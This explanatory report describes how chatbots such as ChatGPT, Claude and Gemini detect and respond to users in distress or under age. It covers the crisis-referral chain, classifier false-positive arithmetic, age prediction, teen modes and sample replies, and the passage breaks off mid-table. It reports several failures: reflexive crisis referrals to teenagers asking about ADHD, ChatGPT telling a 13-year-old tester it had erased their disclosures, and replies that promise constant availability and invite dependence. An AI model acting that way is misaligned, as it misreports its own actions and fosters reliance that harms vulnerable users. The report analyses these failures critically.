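# How chatbots treat users in distress, and how interface design affects whether people reach help

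## What happens between a distressed message and human help?

Developers offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as assistants for writing, coding and looking things up. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional person. Both kinds get messages from people who are suicidal, psychotic, very dependent on the chatbot, or under age. Developers do not market general-purpose chatbots as health technology, but many people use them that way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* cites a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in which 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. It also cites a 2026 study in JAMA Pediatrics that found as many as 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults doing the same.

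Distress is emotional suffering of any degree. It becomes a crisis when it brings a near-term risk of serious harm, as suicidal intent and acute psychosis do. A person in crisis usually needs help from another person, and a crisis line is often the quickest way to reach one. Crisis lines are free services where trained people answer by phone, text or chat. Anyone who needs one now can call or text 988 in the US, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or find a local service through the online directory Find a Helpline.

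### The chain

Six things have to happen before a message to a chatbot turns into a conversation with a trained human.

1. The user discloses. Plenty of people never mention what is wrong, or only hint at it, or present it as a question about a friend.
2. The system detects. Often this is the job of a classifier, a small model that scans conversations and flags those of a given kind. It will miss some people in danger and flag others who are fine (false positives).
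3. The model replies. A good reply may contain a referral, meaning a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. A poor one may omit it, or bury it.
4. The interface shows help. Many products have a crisis banner, a panel of help options that the interface displays and the model does not write. The user may dismiss it, or find a number that does not work in their country.
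5. The user acts. They have to pick up the phone or open another window, usually alone and at a bad moment.
6. A human answers. At busy times there is a wait, and some people hang up.

A chatbot can show a crisis banner alongside the model's reply. In Claude, for instance, a separate detection system triggers the banner, so a user can see a crisis line even if the model never mentions one.

Losses compound across the six steps. If, hypothetically, nine in ten people get through each step, about half reach a human (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53). If seven in ten do, about one in eight reach one. No developer seems to have published real rates for the whole chain. Because losses compound, improving a single step can achieve less than expected. For example, if only one in twenty people who see a helpline number use it, flawless detection will not raise that share.

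NPR reported on a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in early 2025. She had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT answered with a six-step plan that listed the 988 crisis line in the second step, under emergency contacts, after advice on identifying triggers and listing ways to cope. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her mother thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. One case cannot show that a shorter reply would have changed anything, and OpenAI has since reworked ChatGPT's replies. But the case does show that a referral in a transcript is weak evidence that the user got help. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs a connection to a human who can assess the risk and get them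 to care.

A few products can connect users to help without the user having to act. Staff read flagged conversations and may alert someone the user knows. This route can also fail if conversations wait too long in the reviewers' queue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

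The number of calls to 988 is also an incomplete measure of whether people are safe. Someone who reaches a crisis line may still be in danger, and the count would leave out people who calm down while they type or phone a sister instead.

### What a crisis line does

Crisis lines are much older than chatbots. Samaritans began in London in 1953, when the priest Chad Varah advertised a telephone number for people contemplating suicide. The American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local centers that share one number. Callers have been able to reach it by dialing 988 since July 2022; before that, they had to dial a ten-digit number.

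Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* gives a fair description of what a first-time caller can expect. Anthropic prepared it with ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of helplines, and Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The person who answers may be a volunteer, a counselor or someone who has been through something similar. They listen, ask questions to understand the situation, and can work out with the caller how to stay safe for now. They can also point the caller to longer-term care, which a crisis line does not provide. Callers do not have to give a name or be at breaking point, and many lines take calls from people who are worried about someone else.

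Conversations with a helpline are generally confidential. The main exception is when the responder believes there is an immediate and serious risk to someone's safety, and even then they typically try to work with the caller first. Policies differ between lines, so callers can ask. During a wait, Anthropic suggests staying on the line, trying chat instead of the phone, or contacting a different service. Another option is to fill in a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. It is best to make the plan at a calmer time, before it is needed.

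Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counseling reduces distress. That is roughly right. For example, a 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers to US crisis centers were less suicidal at the end of the call than at the start. But leaving half the callers unanswered for comparison would be unethical, so such studies compare callers with themselves earlier in the call, and some would have felt better anyway. The evidence that crisis lines relieve distress during the call is firmer than the evidence that they prevent deaths.

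### Degrees of suicidal thinking

"Suicidal" covers everything from a passing wish not to wake up to a plan for tonight, and a sensible response to one would be a poor response to the other. Clinicians commonly grade the difference with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues published in 2011. Several tests of chatbots borrow it. It has five levels of suicidal thinking:

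1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. active thoughts of killing oneself, without any idea of how;
3. active thoughts that include a possible method, but no intention of acting;
4. active thoughts with some intention of acting, but no worked-out plan;
5. a specific plan, with the intention of carrying it out.

Clinicians call the first level passive ideation and the other four active. A separate part of the scale records behavior, such as preparations and past attempts, because a person can score low on thoughts this week and still have a serious history. Reaching level four, where intent first appears, usually triggers urgent action. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, but in a study of adolescents who had already made an attempt, Posner and colleagues found that the worst level a patient had ever reached predicted further attempts.

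A clinician places someone on the scale by asking a series of questions, but a chatbot that does not ask has to guess from what the user wrote.

### How many people

The estimates that everyone quotes come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which appeared on October 27 of that year. The company estimated what share of its weekly users, and what share of all messages, showed signs of three kinds of trouble. Around that time OpenAI (2025) gave its audience as more than 800 million people a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, has 1.2 billion. Multiplying out gives these numbers:

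| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

NPR's figure for the first row is 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. The last column assumes that the rates have not changed since October 2025, though they may well have. OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed.

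The rows also overlap, since one person can be both suicidal and heavily attached to the chatbot, so adding them up overstates the total. Together, the three rows cover between 0.15% and 0.37% of users. With 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 to 4.4 million people in a week. The number over a year would be larger, because they won't all be the same people each week.

A harder problem is that the events are rare. OpenAI compares detecting them to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the tool behind the estimates wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors alone would equal two thirds of the suicide figure and exceed the psychosis figure. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives in order to find more of the real cases, but it does not give the error rate or say whether it corrected the estimates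 for these errors.

Other errors run the opposite way, because the 0.15% covers only users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent. OpenAI did not tie this category to the Columbia scale, but the wording suggests the scale's upper levels, so it would probably exclude users who only wish to be dead, as well as those who conceal their intent. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts short of intent, yet it is only a third as large. If these users write about as much as everyone else, most of what they send is about something else. That fits the woman in NPR's story, who mainly used ChatGPT for things like recipes and cover letters.

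The user count may also be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, according to which the method can count one person several times. Someone with two accounts is counted twice, and so may be someone who visits without logging in and later clears their cookies. If OpenAI calculated its percentages from the same inflated count, the duplicates mostly cancel out in the table, and the number of people in distress is too high only where the same person showed signs of distress under two identities.

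Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. Anthropic analyzed about 4.46 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and found that 2.9% were emotional conversations, such as counseling, coaching or companionship. Most of those were far from a crisis, and the percentage is of conversations, not people. Anthropic later studied requests for personal guidance, a different category, in a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Counting crisis banners would not give the number of users at risk either, because Anthropic designed its detection to also pick up people who want to help someone else in distress and some fiction with heavy themes of suicide.

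Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. A small group of teenagers could still be in serious trouble even if average use is under 15 minutes a day. Time spent is also a poor measure of distress, since a teenager can disclose a suicidal thought in a single message.

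### Where the practice came from

Search and social media companies had the essentials of today's chatbot crisis measures in place by 2017, some five years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2010 Google began showing a crisis banner with the number of the US suicide prevention line above the results of certain searches. In 2011 Facebook began letting users report a friend's worrying post, and then sent the friend an offer to chat with a crisis counselor. By 2017 it was scanning posts and live videos with a classifier and passing the flagged ones to reviewers, who could call emergency services. Chatbot companies adopted such measures in earnest later, as usage grew and families began to sue over deaths.

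Chatbots differ from search engines and social networks in ways that affect whether people reach help. A search engine returns a page of links and the exchange ends. On a social network, other people may see the post and write back. A chatbot conversation is private and can go on for months, and the chatbot itself answers at any hour, which is part of why people confide in it. A user who is referred to a crisis line can therefore keep talking to the chatbot instead.

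Designers use the word "friction" for any extra step, delay, cost or uncertainty between wanting to do something and doing it. Having to copy a number into a phone is friction, and so is not knowing whether the person who answers will send the police. Developers can also add friction on purpose, as OpenAI does with reminders to take a break during long sessions. Safety by design, a phrase that Australia's online safety regulator has promoted since the late 2010s, means building a product so that normal use lowers the risk of harm, instead of dealing with harm afterwards. For a user in crisis, that would mean making it at least as easy to reach a human as to send the next message.

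Most products offer a number or a link and leave the handoff, the passage from chatbot to human helper, to the user. In a warm handoff, the first party stays until the second has answered. Wilcox would go further and have a trained person join the chat to ask what is going on.

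## How does a chatbot detect that a user is at risk or under age?

A chatbot company can offer a crisis line or a stricter mode for teenagers only to users its systems have identified as at risk or under age. A counselor on the phone can hear that a caller is crying or very young, but these systems have only the text, the account's history and whatever birth date the user entered at sign-up.

### What reads the conversation

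The simplest detector is the chatbot model itself. It processes the earlier conversation every time it writes a reply, so a message about not wanting to wake up can change the answer without a separate detection system. Developers strengthen this ability with training. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google has been training Gemini to recognize when someone may be in an acute mental health situation and to direct them to help in the real world. A model can also use context that a list of keywords would miss. For example, a question that may be innocent in a student's essay plan may be alarming after the user has spent an hour expressing despair.

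Chatbots detect risk less reliably as conversations get longer. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), from an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that chatbots often responded appropriately to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges, but that in longer conversations they missed clues and their safeguards weakened.

The classifier behind the crisis banner in Anthropic's Claude flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm. Flagging fiction can identify people who disclose their own distress through a character, but software can't reliably tell them from novelists, so novelists also see banners they don't need. The classifier and the model that writes the reply can each catch cases the other misses, but they read the same text, so both will probably miss a user who hides what is wrong.

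In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models like GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Routing means that software chooses which of several models will answer, and a reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI said that GPT-5-thinking applied safety guidelines more consistently. Routing may improve the answer for people whom an earlier check has already identified as in distress, but it doesn't identify them itself. Some users complained that fall that ChatGPT had moved them to a model they had not picked. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and its account of the detection changes it made in May 2026 does not mention routing, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT still relies on it.

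### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

A detector that reads only the current conversation can miss a risk that is clear only from an earlier one. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they can't go on, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that is worrying only in light of Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. When a conversation contains something that may matter later, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about it. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take the note into account and calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long to keep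 considering it.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate difficult high-risk cases, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The top row probably reflects new training more than the summaries, because the model already has the earlier messages within a single conversation. All four numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% of cases or from 60% to 90%.

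OpenAI also graded the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality score is more worrying, because a note that misstates what somebody wrote could make ChatGPT overcautious with them in a later chat. OpenAI does not mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general memory or personalization. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but does not specify how long. In everyday chats, its testers found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

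The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. It has not named psychosis, mania or heavy attachment to the chatbot, even though its own estimates for attachment alone exceed a million users a week. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a Common Sense Media assessment from the summer and fall of 2026, includes an exchange that suggests why the notes might need to cover psychosis. A tester using a 13-year-old's account described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget what they had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. People often take back a frightening disclosure, and a clinician would still follow up.

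### Why most flags can be wrong

This example uses invented accuracy figures to illustrate OpenAI's comparison with screening for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.05% of 1,000,000 messages show risk, which is the share OpenAI reported for signs of suicidal thinking. A classifier that catches 95% of those 500 messages would flag 475 and miss 25. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500, it would produce 9,995 false flags, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

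| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |

Catching more of the real cases barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false flags raises that share, but the usual way to do so is to require stronger evidence before flagging, which means missing more real cases.

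A user's chance of being falsely flagged also grows with each message. If errors were independent, a user who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% false-positive rate, and about 10% at the 0.1% rate. In practice, errors cluster among certain users, so a crime writer might trigger the classifier every day while most other people never would.

How many false flags a developer should accept depends on what a flag does. A crisis banner takes a second or two to read or dismiss, so showing it to twenty people to reach one who needs it seems reasonable. An alert to a relative reveals something private. A mistaken alert can damage trust between the two people, and if the relative is abusive, even a correct one can put the user in danger. If 4.5% of flags are correct, a company that alerted relatives automatically would needlessly upset about 21 families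 for each one it had reason to contact.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If a slower model or a human reviewer checks only the 10,470 flagged messages, keeps 95% of the real cases and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, about 451 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so nearly half are right. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic.

A single unneeded referral does little harm, but many of them can. Clinicians working with Common Sense Media judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27. A teenager who keeps getting referrals when asking about trouble with homework may stop reading them and miss one they need.

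### How well models recognize a crisis

Developers publish little about the accuracy of their own classifiers, but outsiders have tested the large models. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from Reddit forums about suicide, self-harm and abuse, and from broader ones about depression and loneliness. Four mental health professionals labeled 600 posts for the test and 420 for development. They looked for seven kinds of crisis: passive suicidal thinking, active suicidal thinking, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. They also marked each crisis as past or ongoing. A post could have several labels, or just "no crisis".

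The benchmark defines "passive" suicidal thoughts more broadly than clinicians usually do. It counts the first three levels of the Columbia scale as passive and only the top two, which involve intent, as active.

Fifteen models labeled the same posts. An exact match means a model gave a post exactly the same labels as the clinicians did. Recall is the share of all the clinicians' labels that the model found.

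| Model | Exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta | 50.2% | 65.1% |
| Majority vote of the top three | 84.5% | 90.3% |

Gemini's figures cover 586 of the 600 posts because a content filter blocked the other 14. A safety filter that blocks text about abuse or suicide also prevents the model from recognizing it.

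Many of the errors were in borderline cases. One writer hoped to die in their sleep. The clinicians labeled this passive suicidal ideation, GPT-5 labeled it active, and Claude gave both labels. Another writer briefly mentioned a fear of hurting themselves in a long post about anxiety over medication. The clinicians saw no crisis, but both models found past self-harm. Confusing passive with active ideation would not affect a banner that appears for both, but it could matter a great deal in a system that alerts someone only when it finds intent.

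A classifier that scans every conversation has to use little compute, so results for smaller models are more relevant here. Byun and colleagues trained three open models on about 4,000 posts that the top three models had labeled by vote. Exact matches rose from 71.7% to at most 75.0% for Qwen3-14B, the smallest, and from 72.8% to 77.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. But Llama's average recall across the categories fell by 3.4 points. It became more conservative in flagging crises and missed more of the rarer ones, which is usually a bad trade-off for a crisis detector.

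Results would probably be worse in a real product. Only 31% of the test posts show no crisis, while 99.95% of messages in the illustration above are harmless, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still overwhelm reviewers with false flags. The posts are also single texts, often long and candid, and the labels cover only the writer's own experiences. A post from someone worried about a friend would therefore be labeled as no crisis, although Anthropic wants its detection to pick up such cases.

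The scores may also be slightly too high. A psychologist rechecked 131 of the test posts because their original labels differed from GPT's and Claude's, and such corrections can raise those models' scores but not lower them. However, the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

### Guessing who is under 18

Minors are much more common among users than people in crisis, so an equally accurate detector would be right more often when it flags someone. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports a claim by state attorneys general that 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors. If one account in ten belongs to a minor, and a detector catches 95% of minors and wrongly flags 1% of adults, about 91% of the accounts it flags would belong to minors. Even so, if nine in ten of ChatGPT's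 1.2 billion weekly users are adults, wrongly flagging 1% of them would affect almost 11 million people.

Nearly every service starts by asking for a birth date or a confirmation of age, but children can lie. OpenAI therefore began predicting users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to default to the safer experience. Neither page gives an error rate.

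Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would detect underage users and move them to its teen experience. Its testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They brought up puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen experience. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who works with the team that ran the test, quotes a reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

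The model that wrote the reply had the right age, but the system that assigns accounts did not act on it. A week-long test of a few new accounts is too small to estimate how many minors the system misses, especially since the system uses patterns over time and may need longer. But a user saying they are 13 is about as strong a signal as a company can get from a conversation, and it is hard to see why acting on it should take more than a week.

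Claude is for adults only, and every user has to affirm being 18 or over. If someone mentions a younger age in a conversation, Anthropic's classifiers flag it for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025 it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is under age. Anthropic's current help page, *Age assurance on Claude*, refers more broadly to disabling accounts that show signs of use by a minor.

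EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported in 2025 that Character.AI was estimating users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to. General-purpose chatbots lack this signal. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed xAI's Grok chatbot in January and called its recognition of users under 18 inadequate.

### What changes for a minor

Some companies ban minors, and others give them a restricted version. Anthropic bans them because it considers younger users more likely to be harmed by chatbots. If Anthropic detects that a suicidal user is 16 and removes them, Claude can't give them a bad reply, but they also lose access to its crisis banner and may go to a chatbot with weaker protections.

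Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has placed users who give an age from 13 to 17, and those it predicts to be under 18, in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents it mainly as a tool for learning, with extra protections around self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. The protections also cover risky viral challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI has barred it from using terms of endearment. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

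Some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers worked when Common Sense Media tested them. For example, ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay. But testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions that they had split across several chats. OpenAI seems to base the reminders on the length of a chat, when it should be limiting the total time a teenager spends. Testers also found no difference between the accounts of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

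Google gives minors a version of Gemini that should not act as a companion. Jones Bell and Richardson list safeguards to stop it from claiming to be human, simulating intimacy, expressing needs or encouraging bullying. They do not explain how Google decides who is a minor.

In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026, it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, but would still let them use its general assistant. The pause applied to users who had given a teenager's birth date and to those Meta's own age prediction classified as teenagers. In August 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to sweeping limits on how minors can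 use Instagram and Facebook, the apps through which many of them reach its chatbots.

Among the companion services, Character.AI restricted minors the most. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then gradually lower that limit. A gradual end makes sense because an abrupt one could distress users who are attached to a character. Teenagers can still create videos, stories and streams with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the Stories feature, in which the user chooses how a plot develops but does not chat freely.

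It is uncertain what will happen to those users next. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running. On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction. A court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Under the sale's terms, the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, including their chat histories. The announcement does not specify whether teenagers will be able to open new accounts, or under what limits.

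### Adults taken for minors

An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor keeps their account but gets the teen experience. OpenAI sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or age estimate. Once the user is verified as an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting their age. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version. For other users, the option to verify depends on the account, and a bug has been showing the verification button in the mobile app to people who can't use it.

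TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were stuck in the restricted mode and that many minded having to give more personal details to correct a machine's mistake. The restrictions themselves are probably not very dangerous for an adult in distress, but suddenly being treated as a child may discourage them from confiding again.

If Anthropic mistakes an adult for a minor, the immediate effect is larger because the user loses access to Claude. Anthropic emails the user a link to Yoti, another age-checking company, and reinstates the account if they pass. Until then, anyone relying on Claude for help has to find it elsewhere.

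Some adults whom Character.AI's early checks flagged as minors had no quick way to correct the mistake. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the service had not offered them an ID check and that age verification was not yet available outside the US. The company told them to send in a support ticket. After the sale, adults who are still misclassified could presumably lose their accounts and entire chat histories if the buyer takes over only the accounts that Character.AI has classed as adult.

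## What are chatbots trained to say to someone in distress?

A user in distress depends on what the model writes next, whether or not a classifier has flagged the conversation. General-purpose chatbots almost always write a new reply instead of using a stored one, so two people who send the same message can get different answers. Developers can only make good answers more likely.

### Rules, guides and grading

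OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a public document it first released in 2024. In October 2025 it made some of its goals for users in distress more explicit. Its models should support people's real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

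Anthropic uses two public documents to guide how Claude should respond to users in distress. Its constitution describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Its system prompt gives Claude instructions at the start of every conversation in the Claude app. Anthropic can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model, so this is the quickest way to fix a recurring problem in Claude's responses. But the prompt covers only Anthropic's own app, and a company that builds a wellness product on Claude has to write its own.

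Because broad principles are too general to determine what a chatbot should say to a particular person in distress, OpenAI also writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes good and bad replies in one kind of sensitive conversation. More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 helped with this work in the months before October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, and others analyzed or rated the models' replies.

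Reinforcement learning is a common way to turn such guidance into behavior. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic trains Claude this way. It defines a good answer using feedback from people and examples it generates from its idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations.

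The result of training depends heavily on the grader. If it gives credit for every mention of a crisis line, the model will learn to mention one everywhere. Something like this may be why ChatGPT offered crisis resources to testers who had asked about ADHD, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### One reply, part by part

OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who, late in a long conversation, believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. It runs to about 370 words and has six main parts, in this order:

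1. ChatGPT acknowledges the feeling. It thanks the user for telling it and recognizes that they are scared and under a lot of stress.
2. It contradicts the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It allows that what the user noticed in the sky may still feel unexplained.
3. It offers grounding steps, which ease panic by turning attention to the immediate surroundings. The user is to name things they can see, touch and hear, breathe slowly and put their feet on the floor.
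4. It gives another explanation. Stress can make ordinary things feel hostile, and that does not make the user "crazy".
5. It names human help. It asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and adds that people in the US can text 988.
6. It ends with an open question about what feels most frightening.

Most of this is sensible, and the second part is especially careful because it disputes the frightening claim without insisting that the user saw nothing. The order is less convincing, because the first person the user could contact appears after about 280 words and 988 appears after 300. Someone in a panic may not read that far. The mother in NPR's story saw much the same problem in ChatGPT's long list of bullet points.

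The reply may also understate what is wrong. Clinicians regard thought insertion, the belief that an outside force is putting thoughts in one's head, as a characteristic symptom of psychosis. ChatGPT attributes it to stress and suggests seeing a doctor only if the thoughts keep scaring the user. A user who stops being scared because they have fully accepted the belief may need a doctor more than one who is still scared.

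Just before the final question, ChatGPT writes "Let's keep talking." This could keep a terrified person company until they are calm enough to call someone. It also makes calling optional, since the easiest next step is to answer the chatbot.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want their models to respond with care, avoid reinforcing false beliefs, and point users toward human help. Graders that reward the same features will produce similar replies, but the wording and the parts included vary. For example, OpenAI's sample reply to a user who is attached to ChatGPT has no grounding steps and no crisis line. "Checklist" therefore describes these replies better than "template". The replies are long because each item that a grader looks for adds a few lines.

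### Suicidal thoughts, delusions and attachment

When a user has suicidal thoughts, the chatbot has to find out how serious the danger is and direct them to human help. Internal experts reviewed test conversations for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. They found the model more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish those thoughts from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no study in which asking about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thinking, although many people fear that asking will plant the idea.

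The experts also approved of the model not promising that a call to a crisis line would never involve emergency services. Such a promise is comforting but untrue, and a user who found out might not call again. Anthropic also instructs Claude, in its system prompt, not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, because clinicians disagree about them and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm.

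Google's shorter rule for Gemini, according to Jones Bell and Richardson, is that its replies should encourage people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm. Meta's 2025 rule that its chatbots should not discuss suicide with teenagers was stricter than any of these. It rules out harmful discussions, but it also means that a teenager who finally tells someone about suicidal thoughts gets a referral and can't talk about them with the chatbot.

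The companies agree that a chatbot shouldn't reinforce a user's delusions, but they differ in how bluntly it should respond. OpenAI's sample reply flatly denies the belief. Google trains Gemini to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact." Anthropic thinks its late-2025 models improved partly because they were better at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. The gentler approach is closer to clinical practice, since therapists generally avoid arguing with a delusion because a person who feels attacked tends to defend it. But users may take a very gentle reply as agreement.

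Users who are attached to a chatbot need a different kind of referral. OpenAI gives a sample response to a user who would rather talk to AI than to real people. In it, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give the user and cannot replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The response rightly doesn't mention a crisis line, because preferring a chatbot is not an emergency.

But ChatGPT also tells this user that it can be there "anytime". Anthropic's experts treat promises of unconditional availability as a fault. They saw it as progress that, in conversations about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 made fewer such promises and presented itself less often as a confidant, partly because this may encourage users to consider other sources of support. They have the better argument, since an isolated user hardly needs reminding that a chatbot is always available.

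OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Under its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive relationships with it or become dependent on it. When it recognizes that a teenager may need more support, it should encourage them to turn to parents, teachers, counselors or other people they trust.

Rules of this kind are hardest to apply to companion chatbots, because attachment is much of what they offer. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, and the company has relied partly on a notice in each chat that the character is not a real person. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI work, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, which lets outsiders read Grok's instructions but not see which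 responses were rewarded in training.

### How OpenAI scores its replies

In October 2025 OpenAI evaluated an update to GPT-5 in three ways. It used live traffic to estimate how much less often the update's replies fell short of OpenAI's taxonomies than the August version's did. It ran both versions through an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the update's replies with those of older models, including GPT-4o.

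| Kind of distress | Fall in substandard replies, live traffic | Replies that met the standard in the automated test, August and October | Fall in poor replies against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
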